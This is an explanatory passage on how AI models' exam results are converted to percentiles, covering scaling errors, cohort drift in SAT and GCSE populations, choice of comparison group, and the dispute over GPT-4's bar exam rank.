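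In effect, OpenAI's formula converts the percentage of correct answers linearly to the reporting scale. Each part of the GRE had 40 questions at the time, so each correct answer was worth one point. GPT-4's 163 in the quantitative part implies 82.5% accuracy, or 33 correct answers out of 40, and any 33 would have given the same score.

The effect of a conversion error depends on where the score falls. OpenAI put GPT-4's 163 at the 80th percentile, and the 157 of a version without image input at the 62nd. That is about 3 percentile points for each point on the scale, so an error of 2 points would have moved GPT-4 by about 6 percentile points. In the verbal part, 165 was at the 96th percentile and 169 at the 99th, so the same error would have made much less difference.

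The online calculators that OpenAI used for AP exams relied on point values from 2019 and 2020, although the written questions came from 2022. Point values determine how much each part of the exam counts towards the total. The College Board sets the totals needed for a 4 or a 5 separately, and can change them when a paper is harder or easier.

An error in an AP boundary usually has no effect, but sometimes it has a large one. Suppose a model's combined total in AP Chemistry is 68, and the calculator requires 70 for a 5. The model gets a 4, which OpenAI placed between the 71st and 88th percentiles. If the paper was hard enough for the real boundary to be 66, the model should have received a 5, which would put it in the top 12%. OpenAI lists only the grades, so readers can't see how close any of GPT-4's totals were to a boundary.

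These approximations cast little doubt on GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. If two models take the same paper and the tester uses the same chart for both, the one with more marks can't get a lower scaled score. The percentiles are less certain, particularly for the quantitative GRE. Anyone repeating the exercise should use a paper with its own official conversion table or, if there isn't one, report the raw score with a range of plausible scaled scores.

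The College Board has since replaced the paper SAT with a shorter digital test, which complicates comparisons with newer models. It linked scores on the two tests using students who were more able than usual, but found that adjusting for this made no meaningful difference (College Board, 2023). A new model's scaled score is therefore roughly comparable with GPT-4's, but OpenAI's old chart can't be used to convert answers on the digital test into scaled scores.

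### Using a fixed model to compare papers

Equating uses people to measure differences in difficulty between papers. Some researchers have suggested using a language model instead. People learn and forget between exams, and each year's candidates are new, but a model with fixed weights can take every paper from the past decade without changing. If its score falls from one year to the next, the later paper may be harder. This method would be especially useful for exams like the gaokao and the CSAT, which have no anchor items.

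*LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nearly 19,000 multiple-choice questions from Polish national exams. It compared four models' scores with students' results in each year, and suggested that exam boards might eventually use models to check new papers before publication. An unexpected change in a model's score could be a sign that a paper was unusually hard or contained a mistake.

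Jassem and colleagues' best evidence comes from the mathematics exam for Polish middle schools. Between 2015 and 2019, Mistral Large's yearly scores correlated at 0.93 with students' average scores. But the correlation was −0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B, −0.44 for the Polish model Bielik, and −0.70 for Gemma 7B. With only five years of data, a correlation as far from zero as Mistral's would turn up about once in 40 attempts even if there were no real relationship, and they calculated 20 correlations across different exams. If these were independent, there would be roughly a 40% chance of getting at least one that strong by luck.

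The biology exam for older students shows how badly constant candidates can disagree:

| Candidate | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average | 43% | 36% | −7 |
| Mistral Large | 77% | 70% | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 36% | −59 |
| Bielik 11B | 4% | 66% | +62 |
| Gemma 7B | 15% | 47% | +31 |

Llama's scores would suggest that the 2016 paper was vastly harder, and Bielik's that it was vastly easier. The four models' average rose by 7 percentage points while the students' average fell by the same amount. Changes this large suggest that each model was answering only a few questions, so one or two could have made a big difference. The comparison was also uneven because students' scores included open questions that the models didn't answer. Jassem and colleagues acknowledge this, and think harder open questions may explain why students' biology scores fell over the longer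 period while the models' scores rose.

Steady scores can be just as hard to interpret. On the agriculture and forestry exams, the models' average barely changed between 2016 and 2017, from 53% to 51%, while the pass rate among people rose from 80% to 98%. The multiple-choice questions may have stayed equally hard while something else changed, or the paper may have become easier for people but not for models.

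Models look more useful for finding mistakes. Jassem and colleagues searched for questions on which a model gave a very low probability to the official answer. In a 2018 vehicle maintenance exam, they found one whose official answer was that a loyalty programme was only for "insolvent" customers, when the right answer was "strategic". An examiner can check a suspicious answer like this directly, without assuming that models and people find the same questions hard.

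In a second test of the idea, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*) gave 13 models the legal questions from 12 papers of the pre-examination for European patent attorneys, dated 2012 to 2024. Average accuracy rose from 0.59 in 2012 to 0.77 in 2013, then ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 on later papers. The same models took every paper, so the 2013 paper was clearly easier for them.

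Whether it was easier for people is much less certain. Each paper had only 40 true-or-false statements, and a model might happen to know more of the law that came up in one year than in another. For a single model, the standard error of the difference between the two years would be about:

√(0.59 × 0.41/40 + 0.77 × 0.23/40) ≈ 0.10

Averaging over 13 models reduces this uncertainty only if they have different gaps in their knowledge. If they all learned from similar texts and have the same gaps, the average may be little better than one model's score. A difference of 0.18 would then be less than twice its standard error. It is also the most striking difference in a series of 12 papers, which makes it easier to explain by chance.

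How hard a paper appeared to be for models also depended on how their answers were marked. Patent professionals graded the models' explanations for the 2012, 2014 and 2017 papers without knowing which model had written them. They gave the highest marks on average for 2012, even though the models' true-or-false answers for that year were among the least accurate.

A constant candidate works only if the model and its test conditions stay the same. This is easier to ensure with a model whose weights anyone can download than with one that a company may update or withdraw, but even a downloadable model's score can depend on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 when Khera and colleagues ran it on Amazon's servers with ten questions at a time, and 0.55 when they ran it on their own computer with one question at a time. That gap is larger than the 3-mark change in the paper's difficulty measured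 with the anchor items in the earlier example.

The model also has to be equally unfamiliar with every paper, or contamination will make the new papers look harder than the old ones. The evaluators in the patent study independently wondered whether OpenAI's o1 had seen some of the questions and answers in training. An exam board could avoid this problem by freezing a model now and using it only on future papers, but when the law or the syllabus changes, the model will start getting questions wrong that well-prepared candidates find easy. Kolen similarly warns that new medical knowledge can change how hard an anchor item is, or even its correct answer.

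A single model, however stable, can measure the difference between papers at only one level of ability. Papers X and Y differed by 6 marks for an average candidate but not at all for one who scored 90. If a strong model scored 90 on both, they would seem equally hard. A model with nearly full marks couldn't detect an easier paper, and one that was mostly guessing couldn't detect a harder one. A board would therefore need several models, spread across the range of human scores.

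Most importantly, changes in a paper have to affect models and people by similar amounts, which depends on how hard each finds the individual questions. The same issue arises between groups of people. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) explain that a true equating conversion should be the same whichever population supplies the data, and they propose ways to measure how far it varies between subgroups. Researchers could apply the same check to models by using an exam whose papers the board has already equated. They would give several recent SAT papers to a range of fixed models, calculate conversions from the models' scores, and compare them with the official tables. If the two sets of conversions differed by several marks, researchers would have little reason to trust the models on an exam with no official conversion.

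## Allowing for candidates who change from year to year

Equating keeps the meaning of a scaled score steady from one exam to the next, but the score's percentile can still change because the candidates differ each year.

Mina's 600 put her at the 84th percentile of a cohort that averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 100. Suppose that next year's cohort sits a perfectly equated paper and averages 520, with the same spread. Someone who repeats Mina's performance still gets 600, but is now closer to the average:

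(600 − 520) / 100 = 0.8 standard deviations

That is the 79th percentile, five percentile points lower than the same performance ranked before. The drop is due to cohort drift, a change over time in the ability or make-up of the people who sit an exam.

The spread of scores can also change while the average stays the same. If the next cohort averages 500 again but includes more very strong and very weak candidates, raising the standard deviation to 120, a score of 600 falls to the 80th percentile and a score of 400 rises from the 16th to the 20th.

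| Scaled score | Percentile with mean 500, SD 100 | With mean 520, SD 100 | With mean 500, SD 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16th | 12th | 20th |
| 500 | 50th | 42nd | 50th |
| 600 | 84th | 79th | 80th |
| 700 | 98th | 96th | 95th |

### How the SAT's reference group went out of date

From 1926, the College Board rescaled the scores of every SAT cohort to an average of 500, as Dorans (2002) describes in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*. This caused little trouble while there was one sitting a year. In 1938 the board added a second, and the two groups turned out to differ in ability. By 1940 it was clear that the rescaling was unfair to anyone who sat the exam with the stronger group. The board therefore chose the 10,654 people who took the test in April 1941 as a reference group and linked later scores to theirs.

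For more than 50 years, a 500 on the verbal section meant the average performance of candidates in April 1941, but the candidates changed greatly over that time. Most of the 1941 group were applying to prestigious colleges in the eastern United States. By 1961 the board's membership had grown from 44 colleges to 350, and government support for war veterans had brought in many students who would not have applied before.

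Students who graduated in 1990 averaged 422 on the verbal section and 475 in mathematics. On the verbal section, 75% of them scored below 500, which had been the middle of the 1941 group. The 1990 group was about 100 times larger and came from a much wider range of schools and families, so the lower verbal scores don't show that American teenagers had become worse at reading.

Education Week (1994) reported that the old scale misled many students, parents and teachers, who took any score under 500 to be below average and thought that a 450 in mathematics was as good as a 450 on the verbal section. The verbal scale had also stopped working properly at the top, where equating sometimes put a perfect paper at only 760 or 770. The board awarded 800 anyway, so leaving out one of the 85 questions could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

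In April 1995 the board replaced the 1941 group with 1,052,000 students from the class of 1990 and set both averages to 500, a change known as recentring. An old verbal score of 420 became 500, and an old 500 became about 570. Recentring didn't change anyone's rank within the 1990 group or the difficulty of the questions, but critics accused the board of "dumbing down" the test.

Recentring went against a 1961 report led by the statistician S. S. Wilks, which had recommended keeping the 1941 scale and publishing better information about current candidates. As Dorans summarises the reasoning, any reference group eventually loses its meaning, and replacing it upsets everyone who uses the scores. Dorans argues that a score scale, like a road, needs occasional repair despite the disruption. Keeping the old scale helps people who want to follow a trend, but recentring makes a single score easier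 to interpret.

The current SAT uses a different scale, based on a December 2014 study, according to College Board's *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (2017). A scale can also shift slightly between such changes. In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) gave students a 2005 test alongside one from 2010 and found at most a moderate upward drift in reading and mathematics scores.

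### Who sits the SAT now

Some states, including Michigan, give the SAT to every student in the 11th grade, at school on a weekday. Elsewhere, most candidates sit it at a weekend because they want a score for their college applications. College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) shows how much the groups differ:

| Where students in the class of 2025 took the SAT | Students | Average score |
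|---|---|---|
| At school only | 1,077,623 | 906 |
| At school and at a weekend | 284,304 | 1166 |
| At a weekend only | 643,038 | 1173 |
| All | 2,004,965 | 1029 |

Without the school-only group, the average would have been about 1171. A student with 1100 would have been below average instead of above it.

The same score therefore ranks higher in a state where almost everyone takes the test. In Illinois, where 99% of the class of 2025 took the SAT, College Board's *2025 Illinois SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) gives an average of 961. A score of 1200 was higher than the scores of 84% of candidates there, but only 75% nationally.

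Illinois then changed the national figures by leaving. It used the SAT as its state test until 2024 and then returned to the ACT, as Chalkbeat's *Illinois juniors score lower on ACT than their peers a decade ago* (2025) reports. In the class of 2025, 121,954 Illinois students had taken the SAT only at school, with an average of 917. Removing them from that year's national results raises the average by 7 points:

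(2,004,965 × 1029 − 121,954 × 917) / 1,883,011 ≈ 1036

The actual average rose by 16 points the next year, to 1045 for the class of 2026. College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026) presents this as a sign of recovery from the pandemic. Recovery may explain some of the increase, since scores rose in every demographic group, but Illinois's departure could explain nearly half of it. That estimate is rough because some Illinois students will have taken the test on a weekend instead, and participation grew in 42 states.

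Michigan is a useful check because it still tests all its juniors. Lohman (2026), in *Just 1 in 4 Michigan juniors are ‘college ready,’ SAT scores indicate*, reports that the share who met the College Board's standard for college readiness fell from 35% a decade ago to 26.6% in 2025 and about a quarter in 2026. The latest Michigan juniors will graduate in 2027, so they aren't part of the national class of 2026, but a change in who took the test is a much less plausible explanation for their results.

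During the pandemic, SAT participation in Illinois fell from 98% of the class of 2020 to 80% of the class of 2021, according to College Board's *2020 SAT Suite Annual Report* (2020) and its 2021 edition. The national average score rose from 1051 to 1061 over the same two classes, then fell to 1028 by 2023, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *For the 100th anniversary of the SAT* (2026). The average probably rose because weaker students were more likely to miss the test, not because students learned more while their schools were closed.

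Colleges influence participation too. By 2000, nearly 300 let applicants leave out their test scores, according to Pew. The education news site K-12 Dive cites a count by FairTest, a group that campaigns to limit admissions tests, that more than 2,000 colleges didn't require scores for autumn 2026 and 160 did. When scores are optional, students who expect to do badly have less reason to sit the exam, which should raise the average among those who choose to. Statewide testing hides part of this effect because it includes students regardless of what colleges require.

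Repeat candidates also complicate comparisons between years. The College Board counts each student once, using the latest score. Students who took the SAT both at school and on a weekend, and so at least twice, averaged 260 points more than those who took it only at school. Most of that gap probably reflects who chooses to retake the test. But if practice helps and more students retake it, the average latest score will rise even if first scores do not. A given score would then have a higher percentile in a table based on first attempts than in one based on latest scores.

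### How England keeps grades steady

Exam boards in England set new GCSE grade boundaries each summer, rather than using secret questions to equate one year's papers with another's. Since the early 2010s, Ofqual, the exams regulator, has had them follow an approach called comparable outcomes. If this year's pupils did about as well as last year's in national tests at age 11, about the same proportion should earn each grade at 16.

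Suppose that 20% of last year's pupils earned at least a grade 7, and that this year's pupils had the same results at age 11. The exam boards will predict that 20% will earn at least a 7 again, and will put the boundary near the mark that 20% of pupils reach, whether that is 60 or 70 out of 100. Examiners also look at pupils' work, but the boards rely heavily on the prediction.

After a curriculum change, results usually dip in the first year of the new exam, when teachers have no past papers to work with, and then improve as schools get used to it. Exam researchers call this the sawtooth effect. The comparable outcomes approach protects the first pupils from getting worse grades because of the dip, just as it protects pupils from hard papers.

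This method can hide real progress. If schools became much better at teaching pupils aged 11 to 16, the prediction from the pupils' earlier tests would not reflect the improvement, so roughly the same proportion would get a grade 7.

The approach broke down in 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual tried to adjust teachers' predicted grades with an algorithm, but the government abandoned it after protests, and most pupils received the grades their schools had submitted. Teachers decided the grades again in 2021. When exams returned in 2022, Ofqual aimed to set grade boundaries so that results fell about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. In 2023 grades returned to roughly the pre-pandemic standard.

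| Year | GCSE entries with at least a 7 or A, all subjects, UK | Pupils in England at the 2017 grade 7 standard in maths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21% | 22.6% |
| 2020 | 26% | 24.4% |
| 2021 | 29% | 21.9% |
| 2022 | 26% | 21.2% |
| 2023 | 22% | 20.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test with a fixed standard. The two columns cover different subjects and populations, so only their directions of change are worth comparing. Between 2020 and 2021, the share of top grades rose while maths performance fell. The lowest possible grade 7 was above 79% of GCSE entries in 2019 but only 71% in 2021. A model with the same GCSE grade in both years would therefore have ranked lower in 2021, because teachers had graded generously.

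### Measuring whether pupils have changed

The fixed standard comes from the National Reference Test, which England introduced in 2017 to detect changes that comparable outcomes could miss. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) describes how a sample of pupils takes an hour-long test in English or maths each year, a few months before their GCSEs. In 2026, 6,899 pupils from 350 schools completed the maths test. Some questions reappear every year as anchor items, which put the pupils from all ten years on one scale.

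The researchers used the 2017 GCSE results to find the level of performance on the test that matched each of three grades, then kept those levels fixed. In 2017, 49.7% of pupils reached the maths standard for grade 5, and every later figure is the share of pupils who reached that same standard.

The effect of lost schooling is clear in maths. The share of pupils who reached the grade 5 standard fell from 54.9% in 2020, when they sat the test before schools closed, to 49.9% in 2021. The 2021 sample was smaller than usual, but the fall of 5 percentage points is about twice its margin of error. A model that performed exactly at this standard would have outranked 45% of pupils in 2020 and 50% in 2021 without improving. English results showed no similar fall that year.

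English provides a real example of a change in spread. Between 2017 and 2026, the share of pupils at the grade 4 standard fell from 69.9% to 66.1%, while the share at grade 7 went from 16.8% to 17.6%. If ability follows the normal distribution, these figures fit an average 0.06 standard deviations lower and a spread about 10% wider. The change at grade 7 is within the margin of error, so the exact amount of widening is uncertain.

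The test has its own weaknesses. Pupils gain nothing by doing well, and those in 2026 reported making less effort than those in 2017. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) estimates that lower motivation explains some, but not most, of the decline in English. Anchor items can also stop being comparable between years. In 2026 the researchers stopped using two English questions as anchors because the marking of one had changed and recent news had probably affected answers to the other.

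In August 2026, Ofqual told exam boards to take the maths results into account, which lowered the boundaries for grades 5 to 9. The share of pupils at the grade 7 standard had risen from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9%, and Ofqual concluded that pupils really had improved. The evidence is a little weaker than this 4-point rise suggests, because Ofqual attributed the 2.7-point increase up to 2019 to the sawtooth effect. The remaining 1.3 points are within the margin of error, and the 2026 figure is slightly below the 24.4% of 2020. The rise of nearly 4 points since 2023 is better evidence of improvement.

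Ofqual made no adjustment in English because it saw no clear and sustained change. That judgment is debatable, since the share of students at the grade 4 standard has been at least 3 percentage points below its 2017 level every year since 2022.

Schools Week's *GCSE results day 2026* (2026) reports that the proportion of top maths grades then rose. The lower grade boundaries helped to produce this rise, so it isn't further evidence that pupils improved.

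### Candidates who study with AI

Candidates' own use of AI may become another cause of cohort drift. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study that followed more than 26,000 pupils in a county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. Compared with pupils who didn't use AI, those who did saw their homework scores rise by 18% and their homework time fall from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores dropped by 20% within six months, and after two years their scores fell by 24% in the high school entrance exam and 18% in the gaokao.

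These effects are surprisingly large. About 80% of the pupils used AI, so if it lowered each user's gaokao score by 18%, the average for all pupils would have fallen by about:

0.8 × 18% ≈ 14%

A fall of that size should be obvious in the county's overall results. Pupils also chose whether to use AI, and those who were already struggling may have been more likely to rely on it. In England, the share of pupils at the grade 7 standard in maths rose between 2023 and 2026, while chatbots were spreading. Schools were also recovering from the pandemic, so the rise doesn't rule out harm from AI. If studying with AI does weaken exam candidates, a chatbot's percentile will rise partly because it is being compared with weaker candidates.

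### Ranking models when cohorts change

Suppose a developer tests model A in the first year and a better model, B, in the second, and ranks each against that year's candidates. The exam is equated, and the standard deviation of candidates' scores is always 100. In the third year, a journalist tests model A again.

| Test | Scaled score | Average among candidates that year | Percentile that year | Percentile in the first year's cohort |
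|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first year | 600 | 500 | 84th | 84th |
| Model B, second year | 610 | 520 | 82nd | 86th |
| Model A, third year | 600 | 480 | 88th | 84th |

B scored 10 points higher than A, and A's score never changed. But using each year's own table makes B look worse than A and makes A look as if it improved. Only the last column gives the right order, because it compares every result with the same people.

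A tester who runs a model in 2026 and looks up its score in a percentile table from 2021 learns how the model would have ranked among the 2021 candidates. The comparison is legitimate if the tester names the year, but without the year, "beats 84% of students" sounds like a claim about students today.

Cohort drift matters less for very high scores. A 20-point rise in the average score moves a 500 down by 8 percentile points but a 700 by only about 1. Models with nearly full marks would outrank almost everyone in any recent cohort. Drift matters more for smaller models and for charts that trace progress from models that scored near the human average.

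### Freezing the reference cohort

The remedy is to choose one cohort and use its score table to rank every model. Each result should include the scaled score as well as the percentile, for example "610, at the 86th percentile of the 2025 cohort". Readers can then look up the scaled score in another cohort's table for a different comparison. If the exam is held several times a year, the result should also name the sitting, because candidates can differ between sittings, as they do between the February and July bar exams.

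The tester should also record which students the table includes. For the 1990 SAT reference group, Dorans included about 30,000 extra scores from tests that students took late in their final year and left out about 5,000 from younger students. These choices made the averages about 1.5 points lower than the College Board's usual figures for that class. That difference is too small to matter much, but including or excluding the students who take the SAT only at school would make a large one.

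Comparing every model with one fixed year's candidates works only if the exam board equates its papers across years. For exams that don't, such as the gaokao and JEE Advanced, giving every new model the same old paper would keep the comparison fixed but risks contamination. It is safer to report each model's rank with the exam year and not to treat the ranks as a trend.

Any frozen cohort will eventually go out of date, as the SAT's 1941 group did. Replacing it is much easier when testing models than it was for the College Board, which had to prepare millions of students, parents and admissions staff for new numbers. A tester who has kept every model's scaled score can look them up in a newer table and publish the revised percentiles together. To make a claim about this year's applicants, the tester also needs this year's table, because the frozen cohort doesn't include them.

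## Choosing the comparison group and computing the percentile

Even after choosing a year, we still have to choose which candidates to compare the model with, because the people who sit an exam in February can be very different from those who sit it in July. The best-known dispute about a model's exam result, over GPT-4's bar exam score in 2023, was mostly about this difference.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

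OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which it placed at about the 90th percentile. It listed sources for its other percentiles, but Martínez found that none of them covered the bar exam. The best clue to the source of the bar exam percentile was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam and got a total of 297. They used a chart from a recent sitting to place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile.

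The National Conference of Bar Examiners didn't publish percentiles at the time, so candidates relied on unofficial charts. The best known used scores from a similar exam in Illinois. On the chart for the February 2019 sitting, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that the researchers had cited this sitting.

Most people take the bar exam in July, after finishing law school, and many of those who fail try again in February. According to The Bar Examiner's *2022 Statistics Snapshot* (2023), 68% of candidates in February 2022 had probably taken the exam before, compared with 23% in July. Martínez cites evidence that repeat candidates score about 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. If they are also 16 points behind on the essays, the larger share of repeaters should lower February's average total by:

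(0.68 − 0.23) × 32 ≈ 14 points

The actual gap that year was 17 points, so repeaters account for most of it. First-timers also did worse in February (61% passed) than in July (74%).

These shares depend on what counts as a first attempt. If someone fails in Ohio and tries again in Texas, Texas may count them as a first-time taker. Counting only earlier attempts in the same state lowers the share of repeaters in February 2022 from 68% to 56%.

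### Ranking the same score against other candidates

Martínez kept GPT-4's reported scores and changed the people it was ranked against:

| Compared with | Total (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

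The Illinois figures come from charts. No chart existed for first-timers, so Martínez estimated their distribution from published statistics, assuming that it was normal. First-timers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essays to match that half, so he used the same average for both:

mean total = 143.8 + 143.8 = 287.6

He recovered the standard deviation from the pass mark and pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. New York's pass mark is 266, and his published percentiles imply that about 27% of first-timers scored below it. On a normal curve, 27% of people are more than about 0.608 standard deviations below the mean, so:

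standard deviation = (287.6 − 266) / 0.608 ≈ 35.5

GPT-4's 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35.5, or 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is 31% of first-timers. Another 30.5% scored between 270 and 298, so the share of passing candidates below GPT-4 is:

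30.5 / (100 − 31) ≈ 44%

His first table gives the 45th percentile, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding or from the random draws he used to simulate the distribution. His abstract gives the 48th. In his longer table of scores, a total of 300 is at the 48th percentile, which may be where the abstract's figure came from. A total of 298 is at the 44th or 45th percentile. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later paper, quotes the 45th.

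This last comparison also depends on the pass mark, which varies by state. Using New York's 266 would put GPT-4 at the 47th percentile of those who passed, and using Alabama's 260 would put it at the 51st.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez calls first-time takers the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. He excludes repeat takers partly to avoid counting the same person twice. That matters when combining several sittings, but nobody appears twice in the table for a single July sitting, so "better than 68% of July candidates" is a valid claim.

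People who have just passed the exam are also an imperfect stand-in for lawyers in general. They have spent months revising for it, and a lawyer with 20 years of experience might do much worse without preparation.

### Checking the estimates against official scores

When Martínez wrote, he had to rely on old charts from one state. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* has since given the national distribution for 2023 in ten-point bands, and The Bar Examiner later did the same for 2025. In July 2023, 57.5% of candidates scored below 290 and another 11.2% scored from 290 to 299. A score of 298 is eight-tenths of the way through that band, so its percentile is about:

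57.5 + 0.8 × 11.2 ≈ 66

The same method gives the other figures:

| Compared with | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 90th |
| July candidates | 66th | 60th |
| July candidates with at least 270 | 49th | 43rd |

These figures support Martínez's main conclusion. GPT-4 was near the 90th percentile of February candidates but well below it among July candidates. Its rank among July candidates fell between 2023 and 2025 because their average score rose by nearly 4 points.

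The 2025 figures also provide a test of the assumption that scores are normally distributed. July candidates averaged 285.5, with a standard deviation of 34.2. A normal curve with those values puts 298 at the 64th percentile, but it was actually at about the 60th. The median was 288, above the mean, because a tail of very low scores pulls the mean down. If first-timers' scores are distributed similarly, Martínez's 62nd percentile for GPT-4 is slightly too high.

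He also had to borrow standard deviations. For each half of the exam, he used the spread of all July candidates as the spread of first-timers. Mixing in a weaker group should make the scores more spread out. With a July standard deviation of 17.0, which The Bar Examiner (2025) gives for 2022, and 23% of candidates averaging 16 points less than the rest, the spread within each group would be about:

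√(17.0² − 0.23 × 0.77 × 16²) ≈ 15.6

This assumes both groups are equally spread out. Using 15.6 would move GPT-4's multiple-choice score from the 79th to the 82nd percentile of first-timers, and its essay score from the 42nd to the 40th.

The standard deviation for the total is less certain, because Martínez combined a national average with one state's pass rate. A New York pass rate of 70% would have given a standard deviation of 41, and a rate of 78% would have given 28. This difference only moves a score of 298 from the 60th to the 64th percentile, because the score is close to the mean.

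Martínez's weakest estimate is the 15th percentile for essays among those who passed. He calculated it by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, half of the 270 needed to pass. But a candidate with 130 on the essays and 145 on the multiple-choice questions has 275 points and passes. Leaving such people out makes those who passed look better at essays than they were. Martínez acknowledges that his assumption is implausible, but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out.

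In July 2025, the standard deviation was 17.9 for multiple-choice scores and 34.2 for total scores, which suggests a correlation of about 0.8 between the two halves of the exam. With that correlation and Martínez's other assumptions, GPT-4's essays would be at about the 18th percentile of those who passed and its multiple-choice score at about the 70th, both slightly higher than his estimates. GPT-4's essays still look weak beside those of successful candidates, if the mark they received was fair.

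### The original researchers' reply

Two of the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, told Reuters that they rejected Martínez's conclusion and stood by the 90th percentile. They called that figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less since then.

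The 90th percentile in July 2023 was about 324 points, 26 more than GPT-4's total. To reach it through higher essay scores alone, GPT-4 would have needed 166 out of 200 on the essays instead of 140. With the researchers' way of converting marks, that is an average of about 5 out of 6 instead of 4.2.

If the pandemic lowered candidates' scores, a score of 298 should rank higher among later candidates. It was at the 68th percentile on the Illinois chart for July 2018 and at about the 66th nationally in July 2023. One state and the whole country aren't directly comparable, but these figures give no sign of a decline in scores.

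More importantly, neither argument is a reason to compare the model with February candidates. The 90th percentile is accurate for them, and OpenAI could reasonably have reported it with a footnote naming the sitting. Instead, OpenAI wrote "top 10% of test takers", which left readers to assume it meant typical candidates, and Martínez was right to object.

GPT-4 ranked far above GPT-3.5 whichever comparison group one chooses. OpenAI placed GPT-3.5's 213 points at about the 10th percentile, while Katz and colleagues said only, in their footnote, that the older model was below the 10th. Martínez estimates that it was at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, so GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points by his method and 80 by OpenAI's.

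### How small errors in a score change the rank

Most candidates score near the average, so a small error there moves a model past many of them. With Martínez's figures for first-timers, the effect of a 10-point error is:

| Total score | Percentile | With 10 points fewer | With 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 62nd | 50th | 72nd |
| 350 | 96th | 93rd | 98th |

Martínez calculates that losing 9 points on the essays would lower GPT-4's essay score from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers. Nine points is about a quarter of a mark per essay on the six-point scale, and markers who hadn't calibrated could easily differ by that much.

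The prompt matters about as much. The two prompts that Martínez compared differed only in wording and examples, but they gave multiple-choice scores of about 150 and 164, at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-timers, a difference of 23 percentile points. The effect on the whole exam is smaller because the essays are the other half. With 140 for the essays, the totals would be 290 and 304, at the 53rd and 68th percentiles.

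Running the model repeatedly can reduce the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of questions. On the multiple-choice half, the 95% confidence interval from Martínez's 50 runs corresponds to roughly the 76th to 81st percentiles of first-timers. The interval widens to roughly the 60th to 91st percentiles when it also accounts for the choice of questions. Reporting only the narrower interval would make the rank seem far more certain than it is.

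A large margin makes such errors less important. *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams* (2025)

 describes an energy management exam that GPT-4o took five times. Its scores ranged from 78 to 83, with an average of 80.6, and the pass mark was 60, so the variation between runs had no bearing on whether it passed. Only 29% of people pass this exam, which suggests that GPT-4o outranked at least 71% of them. The pass rate alone can't show how much higher it ranked.

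The tester should convert each end of a score interval to a percentile separately. A multiple-choice score of 164, give or take 10 points, runs from the 72nd percentile of first-timers to the 96th. The score itself falls at the 87th percentile, so the interval extends 15 percentile points below it and 9 above.

### Comparison groups on other exams

Some exams admit only people who have already done well on another exam. Entrants to JEE Advanced must first qualify through a separate national exam, so when GPT-4 placed between the 80th and 90th percentiles in 2023, it was being compared with strong students. Suppose that a million people sit a qualifying exam, the top 200,000 go on to the main one, and a model reaches the 80th percentile there. Then 40,000 people beat it, and if none of the other 800,000 would have, the model is at the 96th percentile of the full million. In practice some of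 them would have, so the 96th percentile is an upper limit.

Competitions attract people who enjoy the subject and have practised it. OpenAI placed GPT-4 at the 99th percentile or above on a semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, but below the 5th on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. GPT-4 may well have been better at biology questions than at programming contests, but the gap between the percentiles can't show by how much, because the two groups of competitors haven't been placed on a common scale. The Codeforces result also doesn't mean that GPT-4 programmed worse than 95% of all people, since most people can't program at all.

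A representative sample, such as the pupils who take England's National Reference Test, supports a much broader claim. A model that outranks half of them would outrank about half of all pupils that age in the country, including those who dislike the subject, though low effort may lower their scores.

Even real candidates may not aim for their highest possible score. Alexander reports that Martínez compares the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who can already run that fast has little reason to train for a faster time. This probably applies more to the strongest candidates than to the rest. The average July candidate in 2023 scored 281.8, only about 12 points above the most common pass mark, so a typical candidate still had good reason to study hard.

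Researchers sometimes mix groups without making it obvious. Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat humans in five of the seven subjects on the multiple-choice half. Their human averages for each subject came from students using BarNow, the examiners' online study platform, while the overall average was an approximate figure for recent exam candidates. People may do better or worse on practice questions than on the exam itself. GPT-4's lead in civil procedure was only 2 percentage points on roughly 28 questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

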